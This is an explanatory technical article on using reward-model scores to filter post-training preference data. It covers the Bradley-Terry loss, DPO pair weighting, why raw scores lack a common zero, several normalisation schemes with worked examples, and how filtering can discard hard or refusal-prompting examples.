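# Filtering preference data with reward-model scores: normalisation, cutoffs and the loss of hard examples

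## What does a reward-model score measure, and what is it used to filter?

Developers use reward-model filtering to remove low-scoring examples from a language model's training data. The scores come from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would be more likely to prefer. Developers filter this way mostly during post-training, the stage in which a language model that has so far only learnt to continue text becomes an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

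A prompt is a request to a model, and a response is the answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate one given response to each prompt, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that trainers mask the prompt during this step, so the model learns only to produce the response. The model also learns any mistakes the response contains.

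Other methods use preference pairs. Each pair contains one prompt and two responses, and a person or an AI system has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model or to train the language model directly, for instance by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### From comparisons to a number

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into one number, the score. The training data contain only pairs of responses, with no correct scores, so developers relate pairs to scores through the Bradley-Terry model. This is the assumption that, for a prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores.

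$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gap is the difference inside the brackets, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg. The chosen response gives times for soft and hard yolks and scores 2.5, while the rejected one says that it depends on taste and scores 1.5. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of judgements would favour the chosen response. If the gap were 3, it would predict 95%. If the labeller had selected the other response by mistake, the gap would be −1 and the model would give the recorded label a probability of 27%.

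Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

| Gap | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

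The loss levels off once the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and rises almost linearly as the gap turns negative, so pairs the reward model ranks in the wrong order change it the most. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out, so raw scores have no common zero. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, reports negative scores for both the chosen and the rejected responses of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons.

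### What the number predicts

A reward-model score estimates how the people or AI systems that labelled the training data would have judged a response, so it also reflects whatever influenced their judgements. Some of those influences may not have been preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places annotators' answers on a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones partly created by asking, to answers with no preference behind them, but the training loss treats them all the same way.

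*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who showed that lists, links, bold text and emojis also affect which answers reward models score higher. A filter that uses such a model will discard some answers because they are plainly formatted.

A reward-model score reflects correctness only to the extent that the labellers noticed and rewarded it. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known solutions. Several language models wrote solutions to each problem, and the researchers compared their scores with that of the reference solution. Under the original version of one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an incorrect solution outscored the reference in more than 12% of cases. The next version did substantially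 better, so the figure is weak evidence about other reward models. Still, these errors occurred in school mathematics, where right and wrong answers are about as easy to tell apart as in any subject.

Reward models are less reliable on factual claims. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compared wrong answers from models instructed to insert subtle errors with wrong answers from models that erred unprompted. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect, and they are presumably the kind that a filter mostly has to catch in real training data.

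A dangerous response, like a false one, scores low if the labellers marked such responses down, but otherwise it may not. The standard test of a reward model also measures only agreement with labels. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting half.

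Developers know all this but still use the scores for a practical reason. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) acknowledges that reward-model scores have known calibration problems (responses given a 73% chance of being preferred may not be preferred 73% of the time), but argues that anyone who pools responses from many sources needs a single measure to sort them by.

### Responses, pairs and prompts

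A filter removes examples whose score, gap or rank falls below a cutoff, or sometimes above it. What counts as an example depends on the training that follows.

In SFT data, the score is used to filter single responses. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) scored the single-turn conversations in Tulu, an open SFT dataset, with the reward model FsfairX. Most scores lay between −6 and +6, and the paper suggests that a cutoff of 0 or 1 might yield a cleaner set. Either cutoff would remove a response that scored −3, along with its prompt.

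Developers who can generate several responses to each prompt can also use rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning only on the top-ranked responses. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to every prompt gives five responses, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five highest scores in the same table gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The third prompt now contributes two responses, and the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6, is dropped. If the fifth prompt scored lower because it was harder than the others, the second rule has removed the hard prompt from the training set.

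DPO needs whole pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model under training can stand in for the reward model: its score for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability it gives that response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, divided by the probability under a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is normally the model as SFT left it. The implicit gap $\hat g$ is this score for the chosen response minus the same score for the rejected one, and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit gap put in:

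$$\hat g = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat g)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how far training may carry the model from the reference.

DPO does not need a separate reward model for training, but filtering uses one to check the preference labels. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored both responses in every pair from five open DPO datasets, again with FsfairX. In four of the five, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Keeping only the pairs where the chosen response scored higher would therefore discard 20–30% of each of those four datasets. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some labels were arbitrary choices between nearly identical responses, so the discarded pairs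 are not necessarily all mistakes.

Some pair filters apply a cutoff to the two individual scores instead of the gap between them. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, keeps a pair only if the chosen response clears a cutoff, 0.7 in its example, and the rejected response falls below it. A pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.80 fails this test because both scores are above 0.7, while a pair with 0.75 and 0.65 passes, although the gap is 0.10 in each. The toolkit's scores come from a general language model acting as judge, but the same rule can be applied to reward-model scores.

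The same pairs can also train a new reward model, but filtering them with an old reward model makes the process circular. The new model then learns from the human labels that already matched the old model's scores. That alone will make its accuracy look good on test pairs filtered in a similar way.

Reward-model scores are also used to filter whole prompts. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, reasoned that a vague or broken prompt produces responses that are poor and vary widely. They took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each, and scored them all with a reward model called ArmoRM. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They kept a prompt only if its rejected response was above the median in both score and length and the gap between its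 two responses' scores was below the median, which left 4,538 prompts. The filter removed most of a cluster of 804 passages written as film scripts, with no indication of what the model should do with them. Yu and colleagues read a large gap as a sign of an unclear prompt. It could not be evidence of a wrong label, because the scores themselves had assigned the labels.

This filter also removed every prompt that GPT-4 declined on safety grounds at least once in three attempts, about 12% of the original set. A score can therefore be mistaken for a measure of safety, even though no safety criterion explicitly constrained the reward. Yu and colleagues attribute the effect to the short, low-scoring responses that such prompts tend to draw, many of which were presumably refusals. A developer who wanted to train the model to refuse such prompts would have lost the examples needed to do so.

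### Why filter, and what may go missing

Developers filter to remove errors and to save compute. The model copies errors in SFT, while in DPO they do damage through the weighting of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(-\hat g)$, where $\hat g$ is the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. This weight is 0.95 at a gap of −3 and 0.05 at +3. When a pair's labels are reversed, a model that orders the two responses sensibly has a negative gap, so the pair can get about twenty times the weight of one the model has already learnt.

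Some evidence suggests that removing suspect pairs improves the trained model. Djuhera and colleagues assembled a filtered mixture from their five datasets, 30% smaller than the best single one, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. They selected for prompt quality and task type as well as checking reward-model scores, and they report that filtering on a single signal was not enough, so the scores cannot account for all of the gain.

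In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, filtering cut the training set by 77%, from 20,000 prompts to 4,538. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, rose from 48.4% to 57.8% after correcting for length. But the filter required generating and scoring 64 responses to each of the 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million responses in total. Filtering on that scale saves compute overall only if developers reuse the filtered set over many training runs or needed the responses anyway.

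One worry about both reasons is that a low-scoring example may contain something the model has yet to learn, or present it in a form the model would learn well from. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) describes a case in mathematics. Its researchers fine-tuned a small model on several versions of training data and had three reward models rate each version. The most useful of the original data sources, which was also the closest to the small model's own style, ranked fifth or sixth with all three. A restyled version that produced the best results overall ranked between fourth and sixth. The paper's explanation is that the reward models favour a stronger model's style, which is not the style a weaker model learns most from. The result covers only one subject and one small model, but it is hard to attribute to a bad reward model because all three agreed.

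The DPO weighting adds to this concern, because the pairs with the most influence on the model include correctly labelled ones that it still gets wrong as well as mislabelled ones. Researchers disagree about whether such pairs are worth keeping. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models did better without the pairs whose DPO loss was highest when they were held out of training. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) describes an earlier procedure that takes the opposite approach when selecting prompts for reward-model data. It keeps a prompt only if the current model's response is worse than that of a stronger model such as GPT-4, so it selects prompts that the model handles badly, which the WildChat filter would tend to discard.

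## Why can raw scores not be compared, and how are they put on one scale?

A filter with a single cutoff compares scores across prompts. But the reward model was trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt, which does not determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another. Developers can try to correct for this by normalising the scores (mapping them to a common scale) before applying the cutoff.

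Suppose the responses to prompt A score 4, 3, 2 and 1, and those to prompt B score 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. A raw cutoff of 1.5 keeps three responses to A and none to B. Each score for B is exactly 3.5 below its counterpart for A, so the gaps between scores are the same for both prompts. The scores are consistent with the responses to B being worse, but it is equally possible that the two sets are just as good as each other and the reward model scores every response to B 3.5 points too low.

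### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Take any reward model $r$ and build a second one, $r'$, by adding a constant $c(x)$ that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The gap for a preference pair under the second model is

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + c(x) - r(x,y_r) - c(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

The constant $c(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, before the logistic function is applied. The two models therefore predict the same preferences and have the same loss and accuracy on every same-prompt pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that preference data cannot identify the score of a single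 response, because no amount of it can determine which $c(x)$ a model has learned.

In the example, adding 3.5 to all of B's scores raises them to 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as A's. The cutoff of 1.5 now keeps six responses instead of three, although the training loss is unchanged. Adding 7 instead would put the worst response to B above the best response to A. The cutoffs of 0 and 1 that *Fixing It in Post* suggested for FsfairX scores have the same weakness, because training does not fix what a score of 0 or 1 means.

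Score differences between prompts may still be informative, because one network scores every prompt and will tend to apply what it learns about errors or evasions on some prompts to others. Low scores for all of a prompt's responses may well mean that the responses are poor. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives some theoretical support for this. It treats the score as a function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents prompt and response together, and proves that with enough comparisons a neural network recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. This constant would be the same for the whole dataset and therefore harmless. But the paper's setting allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. Ordinary preference data contain none, so the cancellation above still applies and a single constant is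 not guaranteed.

Sun and colleagues also define order consistency, the property that a filter with one cutoff needs. The learned scores must put any two prompt-response pairs in the same order as the true rewards do. Any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves this order, so a model can compress or stretch its scores without harm. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can change the order of responses to different prompts.

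The unit of the scores is better defined than their zero, because doubling every score changes the predictions. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. But the unit still depends on who labelled the data. Suppose the true difference in quality between two responses is $\Delta$ and annotators pick the better one with probability $\sigma(b\Delta)$, where $b$ is higher for more discerning annotators. A reward model that fits their labels perfectly will learn a gap of $b\Delta$. If one group of annotators has twice the $b$ of another, its reward model's scores will have twice the range, even though both models rank every response identically. A cutoff chosen for one reward model therefore cannot be used for another without adjustment.

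### One rule for the whole dataset

The z-score expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

$$z(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all scores in the dataset and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. In the example $\mu$ is 0.75 and $s$ is 2.08. The scores for A become 1.56, 1.08, 0.60 and 0.12, while those for B become −0.12, −0.60, −1.08 and −1.56. A cutoff of 0 keeps everything from A and nothing from B, which is even more lopsided than the raw cutoff. The rule preserves the order of all responses and the relative sizes of all gaps, and it allows a cutoff such as "half a standard deviation above the mean" to be used for reward models with different ranges. But it does not remove $c(x)$, because it shifts and rescales all scores in the same way. Every cutoff on the z-score is therefore equivalent to a cutoff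 on the raw score.

Min-max normalisation maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$m(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

With a lowest score of −2.5 and a highest of 4, A's four responses scale to 1, 0.85, 0.69 and 0.54, and B's best scales to 0.46. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore keeps four responses, all from A. If a third prompt adds one response that scores 14, the range grows from 6.5 to 16.5, and the raw score equivalent to the cutoff rises from 0.75 to 5.75. The best response to A drops from 1 to 0.39, and the cutoff keeps only the new response.

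Extreme scores are also among the least reliable. Converting a preference probability $p$ into a score gap means inverting the logistic function, which multiplies a small error in $p$ by about $1/(p(1-p))$. This factor is 4 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 101 when $p$ is 0.99. For this reason, Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. Min-max normalisation sets its scale using the lowest and highest scores, which are the hardest to estimate.

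Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, used min-max to compare ten reward models. They generated five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, had every reward model score them, and normalised each model's scores over the whole dataset. For every two reward models they then picked the ten response pairs on which the normalised gaps differed most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. Because the method works with gaps, most of the trouble disappears:

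$$m(x,y_1) - m(x,y_2) = \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

The prompt constant cancels in the numerator but can still affect the denominator, because a model whose constants vary widely between prompts has a wider range of scores. A single outlier also widens the range. A raw gap of 2 becomes 0.2 when divided by a range of 10, but only 0.1 when divided by a range of 20.

Normalisation cannot change which response a reward model scores higher within a pair, but it affects which pairs enter the test. A reward model with large normalised gaps will have more influence on the selection, and the selected pairs will tend to be ones on which it is confident. Agreement with Claude ranged from 91.6% for the best model to 24.9% for the worst, and the ranking differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate some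 reward models. The choice of scale could also explain part of the difference, and rerunning the test with z-scores or ranks would help to check this.

The percentile rank replaces each score with the share of all scores that are no higher:

$$q(x,y) = \frac{\text{number of scores} \le r(x,y)}{\text{number of scores}}$$

The four responses to A now have percentile ranks of 100%, 87.5%, 75% and 62.5%, and B's best response has 50%. Keeping everything above 50% again keeps all four responses to A and none to B. Adding the outlier lowers A's worst response only from 62.5% to 55.6%, so it still passes. Percentile ranks also stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, so they transfer better than the other rules between reward models with different ranges. However, they discard the distances between scores, so a response at 14 ranks just one place above a response at 4. The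 cutoff also fixes the retention rate in advance, so half the responses are removed even if every response in the dataset is good.

### When the sigmoid saturates

The sigmoid, or logistic function, $\sigma$ converts each score to $\sigma(r(x,y))$, which lies between 0 and 1. It uses no statistics from the dataset, so outliers don't affect how other scores are converted. A's responses become 0.98, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, while B's become 0.62, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.08. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps five responses, all of A's and the best of B's. Because the Bradley-Terry model assigns probabilities only to differences between scores, 0.98 is the probability that the response would beat another response to the same prompt that scores 0. It is not the probability that the response is good, and nobody has checked how good a response scoring 0 would be.

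The sigmoid also flattens far from zero. If all of A's scores were 10 points higher, at 14, 13, 12 and 11, the sigmoid would map all four to more than 0.9999. The gap of 2 between scores of 10 and 12, which still means an 88% preference, shrinks to 0.00004.

Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, ran into this problem with ScoreRS, a reward model for text about satellite and aerial images. They wanted to use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Raw scores made training very unstable. They could lie far outside the range from 0 to 1, and they swamped the other reward, which was 0 or 1 for questions with a checkable answer. The team could not normalise using a minimum and maximum because it did not know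 what range the scores could take. It then tried the sigmoid and tanh, a similar function that runs from −1 to 1, but learning became too slow. The team's explanation, which is plausible but not presented as a measurement, is that the scores probably lay above 10 or below −10, where both functions are nearly flat.

Saturation does less damage in a filter than in reinforcement learning. The sigmoid never changes the order of two scores, so a filter that ranks responses will keep the same ones with or without it. But if most raw scores lie above 10, a round cutoff such as 0.9 on the sigmoid output will remove almost nothing. Rounding to three decimals also turns every raw score above about 7.6 into 1.000, which erases the ranking among the best responses.

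For filtering, Muhtar and colleagues ranked a collection of captioned images by reward-model score, which avoids comparing raw scores across scales. They used the top 30% to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Its average accuracy on six classification sets was 71.0%, against 63.5% after training on the full collection. Selecting 30% by CLIP's own measure of how well image and caption match gave 70.0%, so most of the gain came from filtering the data and only a little from using the reward model to do it.

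### Fitting scores to ratings

A linear fit borrows its scale from an outside judge. If people or an AI system have rated some of the responses, a developer can look for the straight line that best predicts the ratings from the scores:

$$\hat{s}(x,y) = a \cdot r(x,y) + b$$

Least squares picks the $a$ and $b$ that minimise the sum of squared errors. The fitted scores are interpretable because a fitted 7 is meant to indicate a response the judge would score 7.

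*LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that filtered WildChat) used this rule to put six preference datasets on one scale. Some of the datasets had GPT-4 ratings. Others recorded only which response people preferred, including HH-RLHF and a set of summary comparisons, which together made up about two-thirds of the 264,000 pairs. The team scored everything with the reward model Starling-RM-34B, rescaled the scores to a 0–1 range, and fitted them to the GPT-4 ratings where these existed. The fit gave $a = 11.17$ and $b = 1.18$, with results clipped to lie between 0 and 10. By this formula every response above 0.79 on the rescaled range gets a 10, so the final scores can't rank those responses against each other.

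The fitted ratings differed from the real ones by 1.43 points on average. That error is large relative to the 2-point cutoff *LIONs* used when filtering on these ratings. It dropped every pair with a smaller gap, then took the pairs with the best chosen responses from each band of gap sizes. The reward model also agreed with the recorded preference in only 67.7% of pairs, and the fit did not change this because linear rescaling keeps the responses in the same order. *LIONs* therefore kept the original ratings where they were available.

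The paper trained Gemma-2b on 10,000 pairs from each of several filters. Only this filter did at least as well as 10,000 random pairs on both benchmarks, and 100,000 random pairs did better than every filter. Gemma-2b is a small model from 2024, and the experiment tested each filter as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the imprecise scale contributed.

A linear fit can also leave scores incomparable between prompts, which its average error does not reveal. Suppose the judge finds the responses to A and B equally good and rates both sets 8, 7, 6 and 5. The best straight line through the eight points has a slope of 0.29. It gives A's responses 7.4, 7.2, 6.9 and 6.6, and B's 6.4, 6.1, 5.8 and 5.6. A's worst response, which the judge rated 5, now scores higher than B's best, which the judge rated 8. A cutoff of 6.5 on the judge's ratings would keep two responses to each prompt, but the same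 cutoff on the fitted ratings keeps all of A's and none of B's. The judge's ratings contain the information needed to correct for the prompt, but a line with one slope and one intercept cannot use it. A fit with a separate intercept for each prompt would work if at least one response to every prompt had been rated.

### Scaling within each prompt

The constant $c(x)$ disappears if the statistics come from the responses to one prompt only. With $\mu_x$ and $s_x$ as the mean and standard deviation of the scores for prompt $x$, the per-prompt z-score is

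$$z_x(y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu_x}{s_x}$$

Adding $c(x)$ to every score raises $\mu_x$ by the same amount and does not change $s_x$, so the z-score stays the same. In the example, the means are 2.5 and −1, the standard deviation is 1.12 for both prompts, and both sets of scores become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A z-score cutoff of 0 therefore keeps two responses to each prompt. Min-max scaling within each prompt gives 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for both, and ranking within each prompt also gives them identical values.

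Per-prompt scaling is the right correction if the difference of 3.5 points was an accident of training. But suppose prompt B asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and the reward model scored all four responses low because they name a wrong year. Scaling then removes the information that all four are bad. The most fluent of the wrong answers receives 1.34, the same as the best response to A, and enters the training set along with the runner-up. In SFT the model would then learn to give a wrong year. The opposite error occurs when all the responses to a prompt are good, because the rule still discards half of them.

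Dividing by $s_x$ also hides how close the responses to a prompt are. Four responses that score 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 are practically tied, but their per-prompt z-scores are the same 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Sun and colleagues calculated how often annotators order pairs correctly, assuming that the quality of responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution and that annotators have the discernment $b$ described above. When the standard deviation of quality multiplied by $b$ is 1, annotators get about 67.5% of pairs right. When that product is $\sqrt{10}$, they get 84.3% right. This suggests that labels are least reliable on prompts with a narrow spread, and dividing by the spread hides which prompts those are. Developers can avoid this by only subtracting the prompt's mean or median. Wang and colleagues subtracted the median score of responses that the SFT model had written to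 the same prompt, so that they could plot scores from many prompts in one histogram.

Per-prompt scaling also needs several responses to each prompt. A single response has no spread to divide by, and two responses always get z-scores of +1 and −1, whether their raw scores differed by 0.01 or 10, so the size of the gap is lost. Developers therefore cannot use this method on most SFT datasets or on ordinary DPO datasets unless they generate extra responses.

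### Subtracting a reference

Another way to remove $c(x)$ is to subtract the score of one particular response to the same prompt, the reference $y_{\text{ref}}$:

$$d(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant cancels, as it does in a preference pair. The difference $d$ keeps the Bradley-Terry unit, so $\sigma(d)$ is the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the response to the reference, and this time the reference is a response that someone can read. The rule also works with only one response to filter, as long as a reference exists.

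In the Berlin Wall case, a reference with the correct year might score 1.5. All four wrong answers then fall below 0 and the filter drops them, which per-prompt z-scores could not do. But the result now depends on the quality of the reference. If the reference for B is a bad answer that scores −2, three of the four wrong answers pass. When a dataset's references are excellent for some prompts and careless for others, this method replaces one uncontrolled constant with another.

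The table shows what each rule keeps from the two prompts, assuming the references score 2.5 for A and −1 for B. The last column shows what remains of A and B after adding a third prompt whose response scores 14.

| Rule | Cutoff | Kept from A | Kept from B | Kept from A and B with the outlier present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 and 0 |
| z-score, whole dataset | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 and 0 |
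| Min-max, whole dataset | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Percentile rank, whole dataset | above 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Linear fit to ratings | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | depends on the outlier's rating |
| z-score, per prompt | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Min-max, per prompt | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Reference subtracted | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 |

Muhtar and colleagues settled on a reference after the sigmoid had failed them. Their training data already contained an answer to each question, and a new answer earned a reward only if it outscored that one:

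$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-k\,d(x,y)} & \text{if } d(x,y) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With their setting of $k = 0.2$, a lead of 1 point earns a reward of 0.18, a lead of 3 earns 0.45 and a lead of 10 earns 0.86. The reward stays between 0 and 1 whatever the range of the raw scores. They justify the rule by noting that it does not reward the least bad of several answers that are all worse than the reference, which is also a reason to use it in filters.

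### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues derived a similar rule from first principles, also for reinforcement learning. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference, and they want the trained model to favour responses in proportion to the probability $p$ that they are good. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model has a known ideal solution, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by $e^{u/\gamma}$, where $u$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The target is the original probability multiplied by $p^{1/\gamma}$. The two match when $u = \log p$, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies $p$:

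$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

If the second-best response to each prompt in the example serves as the reference, the differences are 1, 0, −1 and −2 for both prompts, and the transformed scores are −0.31, −0.69, −1.31 and −2.13. Moving from the worst response to the next raises the transformed score by 0.81, while moving from the reference to the best raises it by only 0.38. Improvements therefore count for less once a response is good enough, which never happens with raw scores. For example, if two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, few readers would notice a difference between them. With $\gamma = 1$, training on raw scores still multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01.

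A reference has to be good but achievable for the model. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT model and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. To avoid sampling 64 responses every time, they trained two small predictors, one for the mean of a prompt's scores and one for the standard deviation, and computed the percentile from those. The transformed scores gave better results than raw scores at every distance from the original model, according to two evaluators. The models were small by current standards, and the data came from one pair of helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

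Their ablation, which tested the parts of the transform separately on the helpfulness task, is also relevant to filtering. Using the log-sigmoid without a reference, which amounts to a reference score of 0 for every prompt, did worse than using raw scores. A score of 0 represents a different level of quality for each prompt, so it can't mark where "good enough" begins for all of them.

Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing. Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so subtracting the same constant from all their scores does not change the optimal solution. This is why reward models with arbitrary offsets can work well in reinforcement learning. A filter with one cutoff compares responses across prompts, so subtracting the reference can change which responses pass. Applying the log-sigmoid alone does not change which responses pass,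 as long as it is also applied to the cutoff.

The log-sigmoid transformation does matter when a filter combines several reward models. Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while the second has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The differences between their raw scores and the reference's are 2.2 and 2.2 for the first response and −0.2 and 4.6 for the second, so both sum to 4.4. A filter on the raw sum would rank them equally, even though the second will probably lose on helpfulness. Adding the log-sigmoids of the differences is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, this product is the probability that a response beats the reference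 on both.

### Giving zero a meaning during training

All of these rules adjust scores after the reward model has been trained. Another option is to change the training data by having annotators compare responses to different prompts. The score gap would then contain $c(A) - c(B)$, so the offset would no longer cancel and the loss would depend on it. The raw scores in the example predict that A's best response beats B's best in 97% of judgements. If annotators split evenly, training would bring the two prompts' scores closer together.

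Sun and colleagues argue for such cross-prompt comparisons on other grounds. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt, so under their assumptions annotators will label more of the pairs correctly. The proof assumes that one scale of quality covers all prompts. It does not show that annotators could judge, for example, whether a recipe is better than a mathematical proof.

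Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, changed the question instead. Their annotators may reject all the responses on offer, a choice that economists call the outside option. The reward model learns to predict this choice along with the others. For $J$ responses, the probability that an annotator picks response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

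The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option, whose score is fixed at 0 (since $e^0 = 1$). Adding a constant to every $R$ now changes the predictions. If we treat the scores of the two best responses to each prompt in the example as values of $R$, the model predicts that annotators would reject both responses 1.3% of the time for A (scores of 4 and 3) and 31% of the time for B (0.5 and −0.5). A standard reward model would predict the same 73% preference for the better response on both prompts.

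A score of 0 now means "just acceptable for this prompt", because $R$ is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator would choose the response over rejecting everything. Rho and Lee expect annotators to be stricter with factual questions than with creative ones, so a score of 0 may reflect a higher standard on a factual question. A filter with a cutoff of 0 would keep the responses that people found acceptable in each context, but their quality may differ between prompts.

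The evidence so far comes from a very simple experiment. A language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier with added random noise simulated the annotator. The simulated annotator used the same threshold for every prompt, so the experiment did not test whether the method can learn thresholds that vary between prompts.

It did show that a meaningful zero is not enough when a developer picks the best of many responses. Over 1,000 test prompts, the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model passed as acceptable rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with the best of 32. On a hard prompt nearly all the responses are bad, and the more of them there are, the likelier it is that one gets a high score by mistake. Rho and Lee therefore raise the cutoff with the number of responses $N$. If $F(t)$ is the share of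 responses to hard prompts that score no more than $t$, they choose the cutoff $\tau_N$ so that

$$F(\tau_N) = F(0)^{1/N}$$

If 90% of such responses score below 0, the cutoff for the best of 32 is at the 99.7th percentile. In the experiment, the cutoff was 0.26 for 4 responses and 0.75 for 32. Generating responses in two batches of 16 with these cutoffs reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, while average true quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The same reasoning applies to rejection sampling for SFT.

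Few existing datasets record rejections of this kind. HelpSteer2-Preference has a label for pairs in which neither response is valid, but its creators removed those pairs during cleaning. Removing some or all of these cases shifts the zero point of the scores. Suppose annotators reject every response in half of all cases, and a developer balances the data so that rejections make up only a quarter. Every score then rises by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from the statistics of choice models. As a result, responses that annotators would have rejected three times out of four are scored as borderline acceptable.

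## How is a cutoff on the score itself chosen?

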